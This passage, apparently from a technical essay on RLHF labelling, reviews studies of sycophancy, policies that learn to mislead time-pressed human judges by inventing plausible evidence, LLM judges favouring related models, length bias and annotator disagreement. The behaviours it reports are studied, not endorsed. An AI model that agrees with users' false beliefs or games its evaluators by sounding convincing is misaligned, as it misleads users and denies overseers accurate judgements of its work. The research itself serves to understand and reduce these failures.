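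A reward model could still learn from many correct cases that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a reward model or policy on these datasets, so their evidence does not show how the human labels would affect either one.

In one experiment, Claude Opus wrote marking instructions for an AI judge. They covered 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, and each value also had a set that favoured its opposite. Llama 3.2 3B policies were then trained for 1,000 steps on the judge's scores. Nobody mentioned sycophancy to Claude, but its instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

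When the AI judge's instructions emphasised a value, the trained policies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% under the opposite instructions and 37.9% under a neutral judge. Emphasis increased inappropriate agreement relative to the opposite instructions for all 20 values, and the average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. The judge trained the policy directly, without a separate reward model, so the results show the effect of its instructions on the policy. But the researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. The effect was also modest for such one-sided instructions, though it was still growing when training ended.

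Sycophancy persists in more recent models. In the same paper, 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 64% of the time on average. These results confirm the behaviour but don't show whether the labels caused it, because the models differ in every other part of their training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average across the 14 models, more than twice the difference between the opposing sets of judge instructions.

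### Answers that convince hurried judges

If labellers can't tell whether an answer is right, they may reward the one that sounds right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy learns to exploit this. In one task the policy answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

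The researchers trained the question-answering policies against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. This scripted reward imitates how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After |
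|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after training, so the policies had mainly become more convincing. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence for them. Its judges used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they were not careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policy misled people much less often.

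The reward models in this study had a serious handicap, which weakens its apparent evidence that bias in human labels carries through to human judges. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that neither question-answering reward model saw the passage, and that the policy saw only the beginning of it. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When the policy lacks that information and the reward model can't check the answer, training can improve little except how convincing the policy sounds.

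They repeated the training with the Arena-vote reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

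One of the original researchers replied that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help that the reward models lacked. Their check is partial because they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found a milder version of the fault in programming, where the software truncated about a third of the problems.

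The original results are therefore good evidence about training with a judge that lacks the facts, but weak evidence about human labels in general. Some labellers lack the facts, for example when assessing medical advice or long code. An AI labeller without the passage would have the same disadvantage as a person, and the same training might produce the same result. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they note that optimising for users' feedback, as distinct from paid annotators' labels, has led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

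### Labellers with a style of their own

A language model acting as a judge may favour its own writing, which researchers call self-preference or egocentric bias. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a less direct version, in which a judge favours models trained on data from itself or from a related model. They distinguish three relationships between the model that supplies training data and the model that judges:

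- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The main experiments used example answers rather than preference labels for training. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the models that had produced their training answers as judges.

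The researchers' leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. If a judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the rival judge gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and the judge's own figure is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two students. The scores below come from one pair of Mistral 7B students, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini.

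| What the related model supplied | Relation to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Same model | 23.6% |
| Example answers | Inherits from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Example answers | Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Example answers | Same family, older series | 2.8% |
| Preference labels only | Same model | 5.2% |

If the two judges are equally biased, 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% and the other judge's student about 38%. The last row is the most relevant to preference labels. There, the researchers first trained the student on human-written answers, then used labels from each judge for DPO. The result was 5.2%, or about 53% against 47%. Labels passed on much less of the judge's taste than example answers did, probably because a label only records a choice between existing responses. This is direct evidence of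 how labels affect the policy, but it covers only one pair of students.

The effect also depends on the models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, the score was close to zero for both student models tested. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini.

Judges favour their own students' responses partly because of surface features. When another model rewrote the responses to change the style but keep the meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' writing, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. A judge can therefore favour a familiar style without recognising its source, so asking whether it recognises the text does not rule out this bias.

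### Why a related evaluator overstates the gain

The earlier Gaussian example for the KL penalty also shows the size of this problem. Suppose human labels measure quality exactly, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 across the reference policy's responses. An AI labeller scores quality plus a separate taste for certain phrasing, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. One policy trains on each set of labels until its KL divergence from the reference policy reaches 2 nats. People then judge the policies only on quality, while an AI evaluator related to the labeller also favours that phrasing.

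| Training labels | Gain according to people | Gain according to the related evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| AI | 1.79 | 2.24 |

Some of the AI-trained policy's KL divergence comes from phrasing that people don't value. People therefore prefer the policy trained on human labels, while the evaluator related to the AI labeller scores the AI-trained policy higher and overstates its gain by 25%. If the evaluator's bias toward this phrasing were half as strong, it would overstate the gain by 12.5% and still score the two policies almost equally. Testing on more prompts would not remove this bias.

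In AlpacaFarm, a policy trained on the simulated pool's labels gained ten points when the pool judged it and none when people did. A second judge isn't necessarily independent of the first. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy that manipulated the gold judge also fooled GPT-4.1, but both judges are OpenAI models.

Using an evaluator from another company reduces the risk of bias, but measuring the remaining bias requires human judgements. Using pairs that people had labelled, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured its related students more often than it wrongly favoured other models, by 17.8 points. Instructing the judge to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

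### Length and layout

People and AI labellers both tend to favour longer answers, and there is evidence that both pass this preference to the policy. Answers grew longer by similar amounts with either kind of label in AlpacaFarm's best-of-n tests and Google's summarisation runs. In AlpacaFarm's PPO runs, answer length differed between the two kinds of label, but so did the KL coefficients.

Longer answers can be worse. Wen and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which a policy trained against a reward model based on StackExchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality. There is less evidence about lists and headings, because AlpacaFarm's sample answers are too few to tell whether one source of labels encourages them more.

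We can also infer little about individual labellers from an average preference for length. If labellers choose the longer answer 62% of the time, everyone may mildly prefer length, or most may want detail while a large minority wants brevity, and a reward model treats these two cases alike.

### Disagreement that is not error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs on which annotators made opposite choices, using two datasets with several human labels per pair. They left out cases where every preference was slight. Opposite choices occurred in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more reasons for the disagreement.

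| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and a person could reasonably prefer either. The researchers agreed only moderately on the reasons, so the percentages are approximate, but outright errors explain a minority of the cases.

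Treating such disagreement as noise loses information about who wants what. Suppose that 60% of labels favour a short answer. This could mean that everyone wants the short answer but labellers choose wrongly 40% of the time, or that 60% of people want the short answer and 40% want the long one. Both cases give a reward gap of 0.41. If the reference policy writes short and long answers equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the short answer 98% of the time. That suits everyone in the first case, but in the second, 40% of people almost always get the answer they like less.

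Many datasets keep only the majority choice, which makes this worse. With five labellers per pair, the short answer wins the vote 68% of the time, and the gap widens from 0.41 to 0.77. Having the same people label the pair again would tell the two cases apart, just as relabelling separates noise from bias. Labels from a single consistent AI labeller don't show the problem at all, because they contain no disagreement.

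Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way did not detect disagreement between people. The models separated the scores of disputed pairs about as widely as those of pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every individual label. On MultiPref, using one such model's small score gaps to pick out disputed pairs worked slightly worse than chance, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

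On MultiPref, a language-model judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair (74%) as when they agreed (73%). When people disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. A model whose developer wants it to ask first would therefore score lower for a reasonable choice.

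Zhang and colleagues propose instead a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, with a high variance for divisive answers. On MultiPref, it identified disputed pairs better than before, at 0.62, and predicted individual preferences just as accurately, at 66%. A developer could use it to remove disputed pairs or to train the policy to ask about them. They did not train a policy with either kind of reward model, so the effect of this one-sidedness on a policy's answers has yet to be measured.
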